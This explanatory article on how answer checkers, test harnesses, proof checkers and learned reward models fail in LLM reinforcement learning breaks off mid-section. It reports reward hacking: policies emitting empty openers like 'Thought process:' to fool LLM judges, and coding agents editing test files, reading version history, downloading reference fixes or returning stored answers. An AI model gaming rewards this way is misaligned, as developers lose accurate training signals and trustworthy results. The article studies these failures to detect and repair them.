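# Loud and silent failures of deterministic checkers and learned reward models

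## What verifiers do, and what makes a failure loud or silent

In large language model training, a verifier is anything that automatically scores a model's output. Some verifiers are short programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, and others are large neural networks that estimate how helpful a reply is. Developers use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. When the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematical answer checkers, RLVR is now the dominant method for improving a model's mathematical reasoning after its initial training.

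Verifiers make mistakes, and a model learns from incorrect scores as readily as from correct ones. How much damage this does depends partly on how soon somebody notices the mistakes.

### One training step

R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from rule-based rewards alone, gives a concrete case, which DeepSeek-AI described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each step the training system draws 32 questions, and the model in training (the policy) writes 16 answers to each. The verifier scores all 512 answers. The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each score with the other scores for the same question:

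$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. An update to the policy makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also clips the gain from changing an answer's probability too far in one update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the policy.

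Suppose the verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Now suppose the verifier also accepts one of the wrong answers. All five accepted answers then have an advantage of +1.48, so the wrong one can't be identified from its advantage.

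R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million scored answers, too many for anyone to read. During a run, engineers therefore learn about a verifier's mistakes mostly from crashes, logs and curves of average reward, plus any answers they happen to read.

### Programs and learned models

A deterministic checker is code that applies fixed rules. For mathematics problems, R1-Zero had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a rule could check it against the known result. For programming problems, a compiler and test cases scored its code. Proof checkers such as Lean, which test whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement, are also deterministic checkers.

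A learned reward model is a neural network trained to score outputs, usually on examples in which a person or an AI model preferred one output to another. DeepSeek built one to score helpfulness when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare two replies to the same query four times, with their order shuffled at random because order tends to affect such judgments. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments, kept only the pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected replies. It then trained the reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs.

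DeepSeek-V3 acted in that procedure as an LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to give a verdict. Other developers put such judges directly into the training loop. LLM judges count here as learned verifiers because, even when the prompt contains explicit criteria, the network's weights determine how those criteria apply to an answer.

DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy raises its reward through outputs that do not do the intended task. It also said that retraining them takes more computing power and complicates the pipeline. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, again out of concern about reward hacking. This is one developer's experience, and it is stronger evidence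 that a policy can easily exploit a learned reward than that the exploitation is hard to see, since DeepSeek noticed it.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance occurs when the verifier rewards a wrong output, and a false rejection when it refuses reward to a right one. Their rates are

$$a = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad b = P(\text{no reward} \mid \text{right}),$$

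which theorists also combine into a single measure of the verifier's quality, $J = 1 - a - b$.

The rate $a$ is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rewards, and $b$ is the share of right answers that it rejects. The share of rewards that go to wrong answers can be much larger than $a$. If $a$ = 5% and $b$ = 10%, and 4 of 16 answers to a question are right, the verifier will on average reward 3.6 right answers and 0.6 wrong ones, so about one reward in seven goes to a wrong answer. On a harder question with only one right answer among the 16, the same verifier will on average reward 0.9 right answers and 0.75 wrong ones, so nearly half the rewards go to wrong answers.

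Whether a response counts as right also depends on what the designer wants. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that accepting a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is an error if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not if the designer wanted only the answer. These definitions don't fit a learned reward model exactly, because it returns a number rather than a verdict. GRPO uses only how an answer scores relative to others in its group, so the closest equivalent of a false acceptance is a worse reply scoring higher than a better one to the same question. Often there is no answer key to determine which reply was better.

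*Where the Verifier Fails* cites work by Cai and colleagues in which rule-based checkers failed through brittle parsing and model judges failed through reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi find a less consistent pattern across the wider literature, with the direction of error depending on what the checker tests and who built it. Rules that match answers mostly reject too much, but rules that test a proxy for the task can accept too much.

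### Where "loud" and "silent" come from

The idea that a system should fail visibly is older than machine learning. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts automatically on any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside it. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* also requires that other processors be able to detect the halt, which matters as much for loudness.

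Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, applied the principle to software under the name fail-fast. A fail-fast module either works properly or stops. Its code checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and signals a failure if any check fails. Shore (2004), in *Fail Fast*, urged application programmers to write code this way, because the common alternative, automatically working around problems, lets software continue after an error and behave strangely later.

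All of these authors treat loudness as something engineers have to build. None claims that code fails loudly by nature, and if it did, there would be little need for Shore's article.

The other half of the contrast comes from Andrej Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019). Karpathy wrote that breaking or misconfiguring ordinary code often produces an exception, whereas neural network training "fails silently". In one of his examples, a programmer mirrors training images but forgets to mirror their labels. The network can still work fairly well because it learns to recognise mirrored images and adjust its predictions. Most of the faults he lists, however, are mistakes in the ordinary code and settings around the network. They go unnoticed because the network learns to compensate for them. He was not comparing programs that score answers with networks that score answers.

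People often claim that code fails loudly and learned rewards fail silently. A loud failure produces a signal that someone will see without looking for it. The signal need not be a crash; OpenAI has remarked that some faults show up in a failing metric while others creep in. A silent failure produces a normal-looking score and no such signal.

### Four questions about the same error

The claim treats loudness as a single property, but an engineer who has to deal with a faulty verifier needs to know several things about the error:

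- Does it raise a signal?
- Does it recur on the same input?
- Can someone trace it to a cause, such as a line of code or a training example?
- Can someone repair it without side effects?

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, one of the checkers accepted every test answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The checker treats two numbers as equal if the gap between them is small relative to their size. A jump at 10,000 implies a tolerance of one part in 10,000, so 10,001 passes for 10,000 while 501 does not pass for 500. The error is silent because the checker returns an ordinary acceptance, but it recurs every time and traces to one rule. It also looks easy to repair by changing the checker to require exact equality between whole numbers, although an engineer would first want to know whether the answer key contains rounded figures.

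Shore gives a nearly opposite example. The failure is loud, because the program halts with an exception, but the accompanying report doesn't lead to the mistake. It points to lines 6 and 22, and the mistake is at line 17, where the program looked up a missing setting and stored an empty value.

Whether a program signals a problem depends on what has gone wrong. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish a fault, which may lie dormant, from a failure, in which the system delivers incorrect service. They say service can be incorrect either because the system departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Internal checks can catch many departures from a specification, but they cannot catch an inadequate specification. If a test suite accepts a program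 because it omits the inputs on which the program fails, the suite has still run exactly as written, so a fail-fast mechanism has no error to stop on.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for verifiers that answer yes or no. The proof compares two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. Training depends on the verdicts, not on whether they are correct, so the complete training record has the same distribution in both cases, even if it includes the policy's weights and gradients along with the questions, answers and verdicts. Any alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in both. The proof applies whether the verifier is a program or a network. It assumes that the record contains no information about correctness beyond the verdicts, and an engineer who reads a few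 accepted answers and finds nonsense adds such information.

Whether an error recurs does not cleanly separate deterministic checkers from learned reward models either. Gray distinguished Bohrbugs, which fail again on every retry, from Heisenbugs, which tend to vanish when someone runs the operation again. The off-by-one acceptance is a Bohrbug. Gray considered Bohrbugs boring because they are easy to detect, which is true of faults that visibly stop a program. But a fault that returns a normal score can recur many times without anyone noticing. Once someone suspects the error, they can reproduce it reliably. Errors in a reward model with frozen weights are about as reproducible, since the model gives the same text the same score apart from small numerical differences. An LLM judge's errors may not be reproducible if developers sample its verdicts at random or change the order of the replies.

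Deterministic checkers and reward models seem to differ more in how easily their errors can be traced and repaired. A programmer can read a checker's rule and change it, but a reward model's score comes from many weights at once, and retraining to correct one bad score can unintentionally change others.

### From first effect to repair

Gray described fail-fast software as having small fault detection latency, a term he took from Cristian. For a verifier, detection latency is the time from an error's first effect, usually the first reward it distorts, until someone notices. Tracing time runs from detection until someone identifies the cause, and repair time runs from identification until a corrected verifier is in use.

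These stages can have very different lengths. In Gray's timeline of a typical large system outage, the operator decides after 3 minutes that the system needs a restart and has saved its state for later analysis by minute 8. Users are fully back at work only after 90 minutes. Detection takes little of that time because the system has visibly stopped.

In Shore's main example, a developer makes a typing error in a configuration file, and the program cannot find the maximum number of connections. If the program silently substitutes a default of 10, everything seems fine until customers run into mysterious slowdowns, and finding the cause could take days. If the program halts and reports the missing setting and the file, the developer fixes the error in 30 seconds. (Shore's times are illustrations, not measurements.) Both versions are ordinary code, and the correction to the file is the same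 in both. Only the time needed to detect and trace the error differs.

In reinforcement learning, detecting an error late causes a problem that Shore's example lacks, because the policy keeps changing while the error goes unnoticed. At R1-Zero's batch size, the verifier scores 512,000 answers in 1,000 steps, and fixing it later does not undo the updates its wrong scores caused.

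## How deterministic checkers fail

A deterministic checker runs a series of small operations. An error in one may stop the program, or it may produce an ordinary-looking value that the next operation processes normally.

### An answer matcher, step by step

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. A crude matcher might take the first number in the response, convert it and the reference to decimals, and give a reward of 1 if they are equal. In this example, the correct answer is 12.

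If the reference is entered as "12 (see note)", the conversion fails and the program halts with an exception as soon as training reaches that question. If a response says "twelve", the matcher finds no number and returns 0. This raises no error, but an engineer investigating low scores will read some rejected answers, where this mistake is easy to see. If a response says "12 apples, so the answer is 15", the matcher extracts the 12 and returns 1. Reading that response would reveal the error just as quickly, but engineers have less reason to read answers that passed.

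Even a crash in the checker can be silent if the surrounding code catches the exception. A developer may catch it and return 0 so that one bad question doesn't end a long run. All 16 answers to that question then score 0, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. In the logs, the question looks like one that is too hard.

Real matchers follow the same steps more carefully. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that takes the answer after the model's reasoning and converts it to a standard string with Math-Verify, an open-source library. If the string equals the unparsed reference, the matcher accepts the answer. Otherwise it calls the library's own comparison function. It uses the unparsed reference first because parsing can alter the expression, which would silently change the answer key. The report also found that Math-Verify's details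 changed between versions, so a routine upgrade could change rewards even if the training code stayed the same.

False rejections by such matchers are common enough to find by reading a few rejected responses. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. At that rate, an engineer who reads five rejections at random has a 91% chance of finding at least one mistake. False acceptances are harder to find this way. The survey reports a precision of at least 0.99 for rule-based maths checkers, so an engineer might have to read about 230 accepted answers for a 90% chance of finding a wrong one.

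### Where equivalent answers go wrong

Esther Xin's audit, *Where the Verifier Fails*, shows at which step checkers fail to accept correct answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Rejecting one of these rewrites is certainly an error, so nobody has to adjudicate it. Xin also made variants that are certainly wrong, for example by adding 1. Four widely used checkers gave 307,420 verdicts in all. The audit scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it claims to handle, and counted crashes separately from rejections.

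| Checker | Returned a verdict | Accepted equivalent rewrites | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 100% | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Three-step cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | Crashes while parsing (all failures) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 100% | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 100% | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

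Most of these failures come from normalisation, and few involve difficult mathematics. Math-Verify's default LaTeX setting accepts one half written as a fraction but rejects it when a full stop or line break follows. *TinyV* (2025), which classifies false rejections in a large set of maths problems, shows that a rule-based checker may also reject "f(x)=2x" because the reference answer contains spaces, or "∞" because the reference answer is "+∞".

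Checkers can also fail to extract the answer from a response. Some training prompts, such as R1-Zero's, ask for the final answer in a box. When answers were boxed, the string normaliser accepted none of them, and Math-Verify accepted 75.1% or 8.0%, depending on the setting. Xin doesn't count these failures as defects, because not every checker is meant to extract answers. In training, a checker that rejected every boxed answer would be easier to notice than one that rejected a quarter of the correct ones, because the average reward would stay at zero instead of rising.

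The three-step cascade tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then a symbolic one. It accepted every equivalent rewrite on which it returned a verdict, and it crashed on the rest. Counting crashes as rejections would make them look like wrong verdicts. It would also inflate the checker's score on wrong answers, since a program that crashed on all of them would seem to have rejected them all. The cascade also accepts off-by-one answers when the reference is 10,000 or more. It accepted 16.0% of 1,287 off-by-one answers, and the other three checkers accepted none. Testing it only with right answers would reveal the crashes but not these false acceptances.

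Xin ran no training, and models don't produce these rewrites at the audit's rates. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

### A test harness, step by step

A test harness for programming tasks builds the software, applies the model's changes (a patch), runs the tests, stops any that take too long, and turns the results into a reward. Most of these stages depend on the machine as well as the code. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, trained coding agents with such harnesses and listed six ways the reward had stopped reflecting the agent's work.

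A deterministic checker can fail when a build is incomplete. If the harness gives a zero when the software fails to build, a good patch can look like a bad one. In one team's run, the average reward on validation tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150. This signal was loud, but it made the policy look worse when only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the tests. The team traced the problem to the task setup using records of why each attempt ended. Their harness now stops at the first build failure and reports it separately from a zero.

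A quieter fault affected about 2.5% of the tasks that Du and colleagues inspected. The grading script wrongly applied the reference patch, so the reward no longer depended on what the agent had done. If every attempt passes as a result, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, and the main harm is wasted computing. The same fault would do more harm in a benchmark, where each pass counts directly toward the score.

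A test run may time out because the program contains an endless loop, or because a correct program is running on an overloaded machine. In 3,699 attempts with one agent program, the median time for running the tests was 4.1 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes. Du and colleagues leave timeouts and setup failures out of training, which excluded between 2.4% and 7.1% of attempts, depending on the agent program. This keeps good attempts from receiving a zero, but it also means the policy isn't penalized when its own code caused the delay.

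The system that Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* treated malformed model output as an environment fault and dropped it, so bad actions disappeared from training. They now require that the policy's mistakes earn a low reward and that platform faults not count as the policy's behaviour. This rule is hard to apply to timeouts, because it is often unclear whether the policy or the platform caused them.

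Applying the patch can fail silently as well. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, describes a script that applied whichever parts of a patch fitted, discarded the others and ran the tests anyway. The command was set to ignore errors, so a partly patched program received a normal pass or fail. Rajan has since replaced this step with one that raises an error unless the whole patch applies.

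The policy can also interfere with a harness that works as designed, and the tests then pass as usual. Before Du and colleagues added defences, agents read the project's version history, which can contain the fix, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases. The agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Test suites also accept wrong programs even when nothing interferes with them, because they check only some of the inputs that matter. Rajan measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, each with tests and a reference fix (the "gold patch"). A language model tried to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the gold patch on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and counted the task as hackable if the two behaved differently.

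With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were the same, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Both attackers also saw part of the gold patch, which a policy in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. A patch can also differ from the gold patch without being wrong. If differences count only on inputs that the issue describes, Sonnet 4's rate falls to 8.2%.

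An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6%, counting 14 tasks as "hackable". Three of those tasks passed only with the correct fix, which the attacker had labeled as an exploit. Rajan found the error by comparing the attacker's patches with the gold patches, since correct patches and exploits both pass the tests.

Rajan also examined what tests had let through in practice, using attempts from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model's developers had kept these attempts because their patches passed the tests. Among 873 patches that were not identical to the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case that the issue describes. A language model reviewed those differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes; including a second model's review, the range is 6.4% to 10.5%. One wrong fix removed security checks from an authentication service, and another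 recognised the test's inputs and returned stored answers. No person labelled any of these cases, so the percentages depend on the models' judgment. In a newer collection, Open-SWE-Traces, the same method found 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded attempts (2.3%).

Some checkers do much better. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a blinded human audit with one valid and one invalid output for each of 100 tasks. The verifier wrongly accepted two outputs and wrongly rejected two, mostly over numerical tolerance and whether two geometric shapes were equivalent. But the researchers made the outputs using predefined alterations, so the low error rate doesn't show that a policy searching for verifier errors would find few.

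Graders that withstand attempts to cheat can still accept wrong outputs. In Rajan's audit of another set of scientific graders, an agent spent up to an hour per task trying to earn an undeserved reward and failed on all 61 tasks. But when Rajan corrupted the reference outputs, 5 of 40 graders accepted a corrupted output they should have rejected. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward when the other values were missing.

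### Repairs that need their own tests

A test suite is easy to extend. In Rajan's repair loop, a language model writes new tests that should fail on a known wrong patch. A gate first runs each new test on the gold patch and discards any test that fails. One complete run over 11 tasks cost $3.60 in model fees.

Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly failed the gold patch. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one asserted the opposite of the documented behavior. Without the gate, these tests would have replaced false acceptances with false rejections. The defective tests were easy to catch because every task comes with a patch that should pass.

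The gate cannot show whether a new test rejects the wrong patch. Rajan first left that decision to an LLM judge, then ran the tests to check. Execution could check 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked the wrong patch, and 31 of them were correct. In the run without a gate, the judge counted 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, and execution confirmed one. The gated run also had a silent fault. Another job had regenerated a results file, so the run aimed its tests at 20 patches, 19 of which were not the ones Rajan had verified, and no error message appeared. Rajan's later repairs went better, producing a test that passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong one for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data.

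A test suite that accepts the gold patch may still reject other correct solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit that looked for this problem in 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set for coding agents. When a model flagged a test as possibly too strict, a coding agent wrote an alternative patch that followed the task description but differed from the gold patch on that one point, then checked whether the tests accepted it. The usual repair was to add the missing requirement to the task description and leave the tests unchanged. The auditors accepted a repair only if two models found that it didn't leak the solution and the task passed a fresh audit. Of 588 attempts, 184 met that standard. Although the checker was a program, deciding whether the alternative patch was reasonable still took a language model's judgment.

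### Sound proofs of the wrong statement

Proof checkers leave less room for error. Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies each proof, establishes with near certainty that a proof proves a formal statement. But somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel does not check the translation.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports the results of automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings about risky patterns, and the same problem can appear in several versions, so the total is not an error rate. 398 findings come with a proof that something is wrong. More than half of those are in ProverBench, where 199 findings concern axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a solver could simply cite them.

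Some of the risky patterns come from Lean's arithmetic. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. Many programming languages raise an exception for the division. Lean raises no error in either case, so a statement that looks right on paper may mean something else in Lean.

A wrong statement can make a problem impossible to prove or too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems whose original statements were impossible to prove. Two theorem-proving models solved none of the originals, but solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. In training, an impossible statement yields only zero rewards, so it looks like a very hard problem. By contrast, an early statement in the CombiBench benchmark was too easy because it included a condition that could never hold. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the kernel correctly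 accepted a trivial proof.

Reading the statement does not reliably expose such a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. The system translated it back into ordinary mathematics and judged the result faithful to the original. Only a review of the proof showed that two of the statement's assumptions contradicted each other. The developers then added a mechanical check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the same proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. The check turns this kind of silent error into a loud one, but it does not catch a consistent statement that answers the wrong question.

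Language models can help find those mistranslations, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors Ammanamanchi and colleagues were looking for, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

When a statement mentions an undeclared symbol, Lean may by default add it as a new parameter, so a typo can produce a valid statement about something else. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching this feature off so that Lean reports the undeclared symbol when someone writes the statement.

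The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in Lean, fixed in version 4.20.0, let one proof command report success even though the theorem had not passed the kernel's normal check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on the bug.

### Plausible scores from the surrounding code

Much of the code that determines a reward never judges an answer. It stores files, moves scores between machines and matches results to attempts. Fei and colleagues trained a model that decides what an assistant should keep in long-term memory, with a language model grading how well the stored memories answered later questions. The faults in their list of silent failures are mostly in the ordinary code around that grader:

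- The stored memories did not carry over from one step to the next, but files still appeared on disk and rewards were above zero.
- When the link between scores and parts of an attempt was missing, a fallback gave every part the same score.
- A request for all stored records returned only the first page, so the number of records seemed to level off.
- Separate attempts shared an identifier, and completed requests became attached to the wrong attempt.
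- Simple text-matching rules graded the meaning of answers and produced a believable average reward.

Several of these faults resemble the one in Shore's program, which substitutes a default of 10 connections. A fallback meant to keep the system running also hid the error. In response, Fei and colleagues now raise an error when the link to a score is missing, and before training they reopen the stored memory and look for a record that they know should be there. They do not report how long each fault lasted or how many rewards it distorted.

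Du and colleagues found a similar fault in the part of their system that updates the policy. Their model sends each token through only some sections of its network, and training has to reproduce the same choice of sections. The buffer that recorded these choices was about four times too small, and when it overflowed, the code wrote zeros instead of raising an error. The system was recording only 24% of the choices when the team diagnosed the problem, and more than 99.8% after they enlarged the buffer.

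### Compilers and wrong code

The claim can also be tested outside machine learning on compilers, which are conventional programs that many people use and study. A loud failure, called a crash bug, stops the compiler. In a silent failure, called a wrong-code bug, the compiler finishes normally but produces a program that computes the wrong thing.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, which they found over three years of testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. Every compiler they tested failed loudly, by crashing on some valid programs, and silently, by generating wrong code for others. A user notices a crash at once, but detecting wrong code requires something to check it against, such as the output of the same program built with another compiler.

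These compiler bugs may still have little effect on rewards. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) looked at how such bugs changed the compiled code of real software packages. In the changes its researchers analysed by hand, the program's behaviour either stayed the same or would have differed only in very specific circumstances. The bugs are a greater concern in software where a rare error is serious. *Toward Understanding Compiler Bugs in GCC and LLVM* (Sun, Le and colleagues, 2016), a study of about 50,000 bugs, gives the example of a compiler that silently miscompiles a safety-critical application.

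### Tests that change their verdict

A wrong-code bug usually recurs whenever someone compiles the same program with the same settings, but some test suites contain flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on another even though neither the code nor the test has changed. A test may be flaky because it depends on timing, random numbers or an outside service.

Du and colleagues had graders that needed network access, so a verdict could depend on whether a remote server responded. They did not measure how often this happened, but they now package everything the tests need with the task. Rajan ran each comparison twice on the gold patch and dropped any input whose result changed.

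Running each test twice on correct code filters out the flakiest tests but misses many others. A test that fails on correct code 5% of the time has about a 90% chance (0.95²) of passing both runs and entering the suite. Even 20 runs would catch it only 64% of the time. During training, it will occasionally reject a correct patch, and an engineer who reruns the test on that patch will most likely see it pass.

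## How learned reward models fail

An answer matcher can break while it extracts, converts or compares an answer. A learned reward model takes the text of a prompt and a reply and returns a number, without separate steps like these. Most of its faults come from what it learned in training.

### Training on pairs

Each training example is usually a pair of replies to the same prompt, with one labelled as preferred. The reward model gives the two replies scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference into a probability:

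$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Training then changes the network's weights to reduce the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If both replies score the same, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

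The loss has no term for whether a reply is true or helpful. The reward model can reduce it by rewarding any feature that tends to go with the preferred replies, including features nobody meant to reward, such as length. This is presumably why DeepSeek balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected replies in its training pairs.

A reward model's training loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the same prompt and the same set of one-word replies. The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. An engineer who sees an average reward of 5 in a log therefore can't tell from that number whether the replies are good. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect GRPO, because it subtracts the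 group's average from each score.

A reward model also returns a score for any text. Christian and colleagues scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. The tokens included word fragments, pieces of computer code and blank space, and each received an ordinary score. The program around a reward model can crash, for instance if it runs out of memory, but the reward model has no equivalent of the parse error that stops a matcher on "12 (see note)".

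LLM judges are a partial exception, because a program has to find the verdict in the text they write and can report an error if it is missing. When a judge ran out of space before reaching a verdict, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, counted the result as half an acceptance. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but in a training run the same default would hide the fault, as the default of 10 connections does in Shore's example.

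### Reproducible errors with no line to fix

One of the ten reward models, which has 3 billion weights, scored possible answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It gave "freedom" 3.36, one of its highest scores. It gave "homosexuals" −11.31, one of the lowest scores in its vocabulary and lower than the scores for most of the code fragments.

Anyone with the weights can reproduce that score by running the model once, but finding its cause is much harder. No rule in the model mentions the word, and the weights that produce this score also help produce all the others. Christian and colleagues suspect the preference data, in which identity groups may appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected replies. To confirm this, someone would have to change those examples, retrain the reward model and compare the scores.

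An engineer can confirm individual bad scores from a reward model without learning how many others there are. By contrast, *Where the Verifier Fails* could describe a checker's off-by-one error completely, because the checker's tolerance determines which reference answers the error affects.

### Searching for hidden preferences

Christian and colleagues' method audits reward models for unintended preferences. Nine of the ten models they tested ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, so a good benchmark result did not rule out such preferences.

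Some of the audit's findings look harmless. For example, two models from the same developer ranked words quite differently, with one favouring "love" and "wonder" and the other "freedom" and "opportunity". The models' tendency to give more common words higher scores is harder to defend, because how common a word is should have little to do with whether it names the best or worst thing ever. All ten models showed this tendency when the prompt asked for the best thing ever. Positive words are also more common in English, and once the researchers controlled for this, the effect remained clear in only two models. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, it remained in eight.

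The researchers suggest that this preference comes from the base model, the general language model that developers turn into a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tests the wider idea that base models pass on their values. It finds systematic differences between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, and similar differences between the base models themselves. Its researchers then trained their own reward models on different base models, keeping the source and amount of preference data the same, and the differences appeared again.

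So an error in a reward model can predate its preference data, and an engineer who searched the training pairs for the cause would not find it. The experiment shows that people can trace some errors in learned models to the choice of base model, but such a broad factor is much less useful for making a repair than a line number.

These audits scored one-word answers to an odd question, which are far from what a policy normally writes, although Christian and colleagues found similar biases in longer sequences that they built by automated search. A low score for a word also doesn't prove that a policy trained on the reward model would treat people differently.

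### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a more damaging error when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and output yes or no. The policy stopped solving problems and began writing only opening phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently accepted. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, "Thought Process:" eventually made up 94.26% of the policy's outputs.

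Each empty answer earned the same reward of 1 as a correct one, so the reward did not reveal the failure. However, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved abruptly away from the reference copy. Reading a single output would also have revealed the problem.

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten replies that contain no answer, including a blank space, a colon and "Let's solve this problem step by step." They used questions from five sets, ranging from school arithmetic to general knowledge. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of ordinary model answers.

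| Judge | Empty replies accepted, average | Worst combination of reply and question set | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

All these judges did well on ordinary answers, and much better than Math-Verify, which scored 67.0% on the same test. Qwen2.5-72B also agreed closely with human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Someone choosing a judge on these figures would have no reason to expect it to accept two-thirds of empty replies. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Still, the gap between the last column and the others is a reason to test any judge on both kinds of input.

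The errors also don't follow an obvious pattern. When given a blank space as the answer, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it for none of the general-knowledge questions but for 57.7% of the questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were harder to fool than those with 32 or 72 billion. The smallest model accepted the fewest empty replies, but its grades for ordinary answers barely matched the human graders'.

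### Rewarding the look of reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) studied two families of these models for mathematics. The Skywork models estimate how likely a solution is to succeed, and the score after the last step is the reward. The Qwen model detects the first wrong step, so the reward is the lowest step score.

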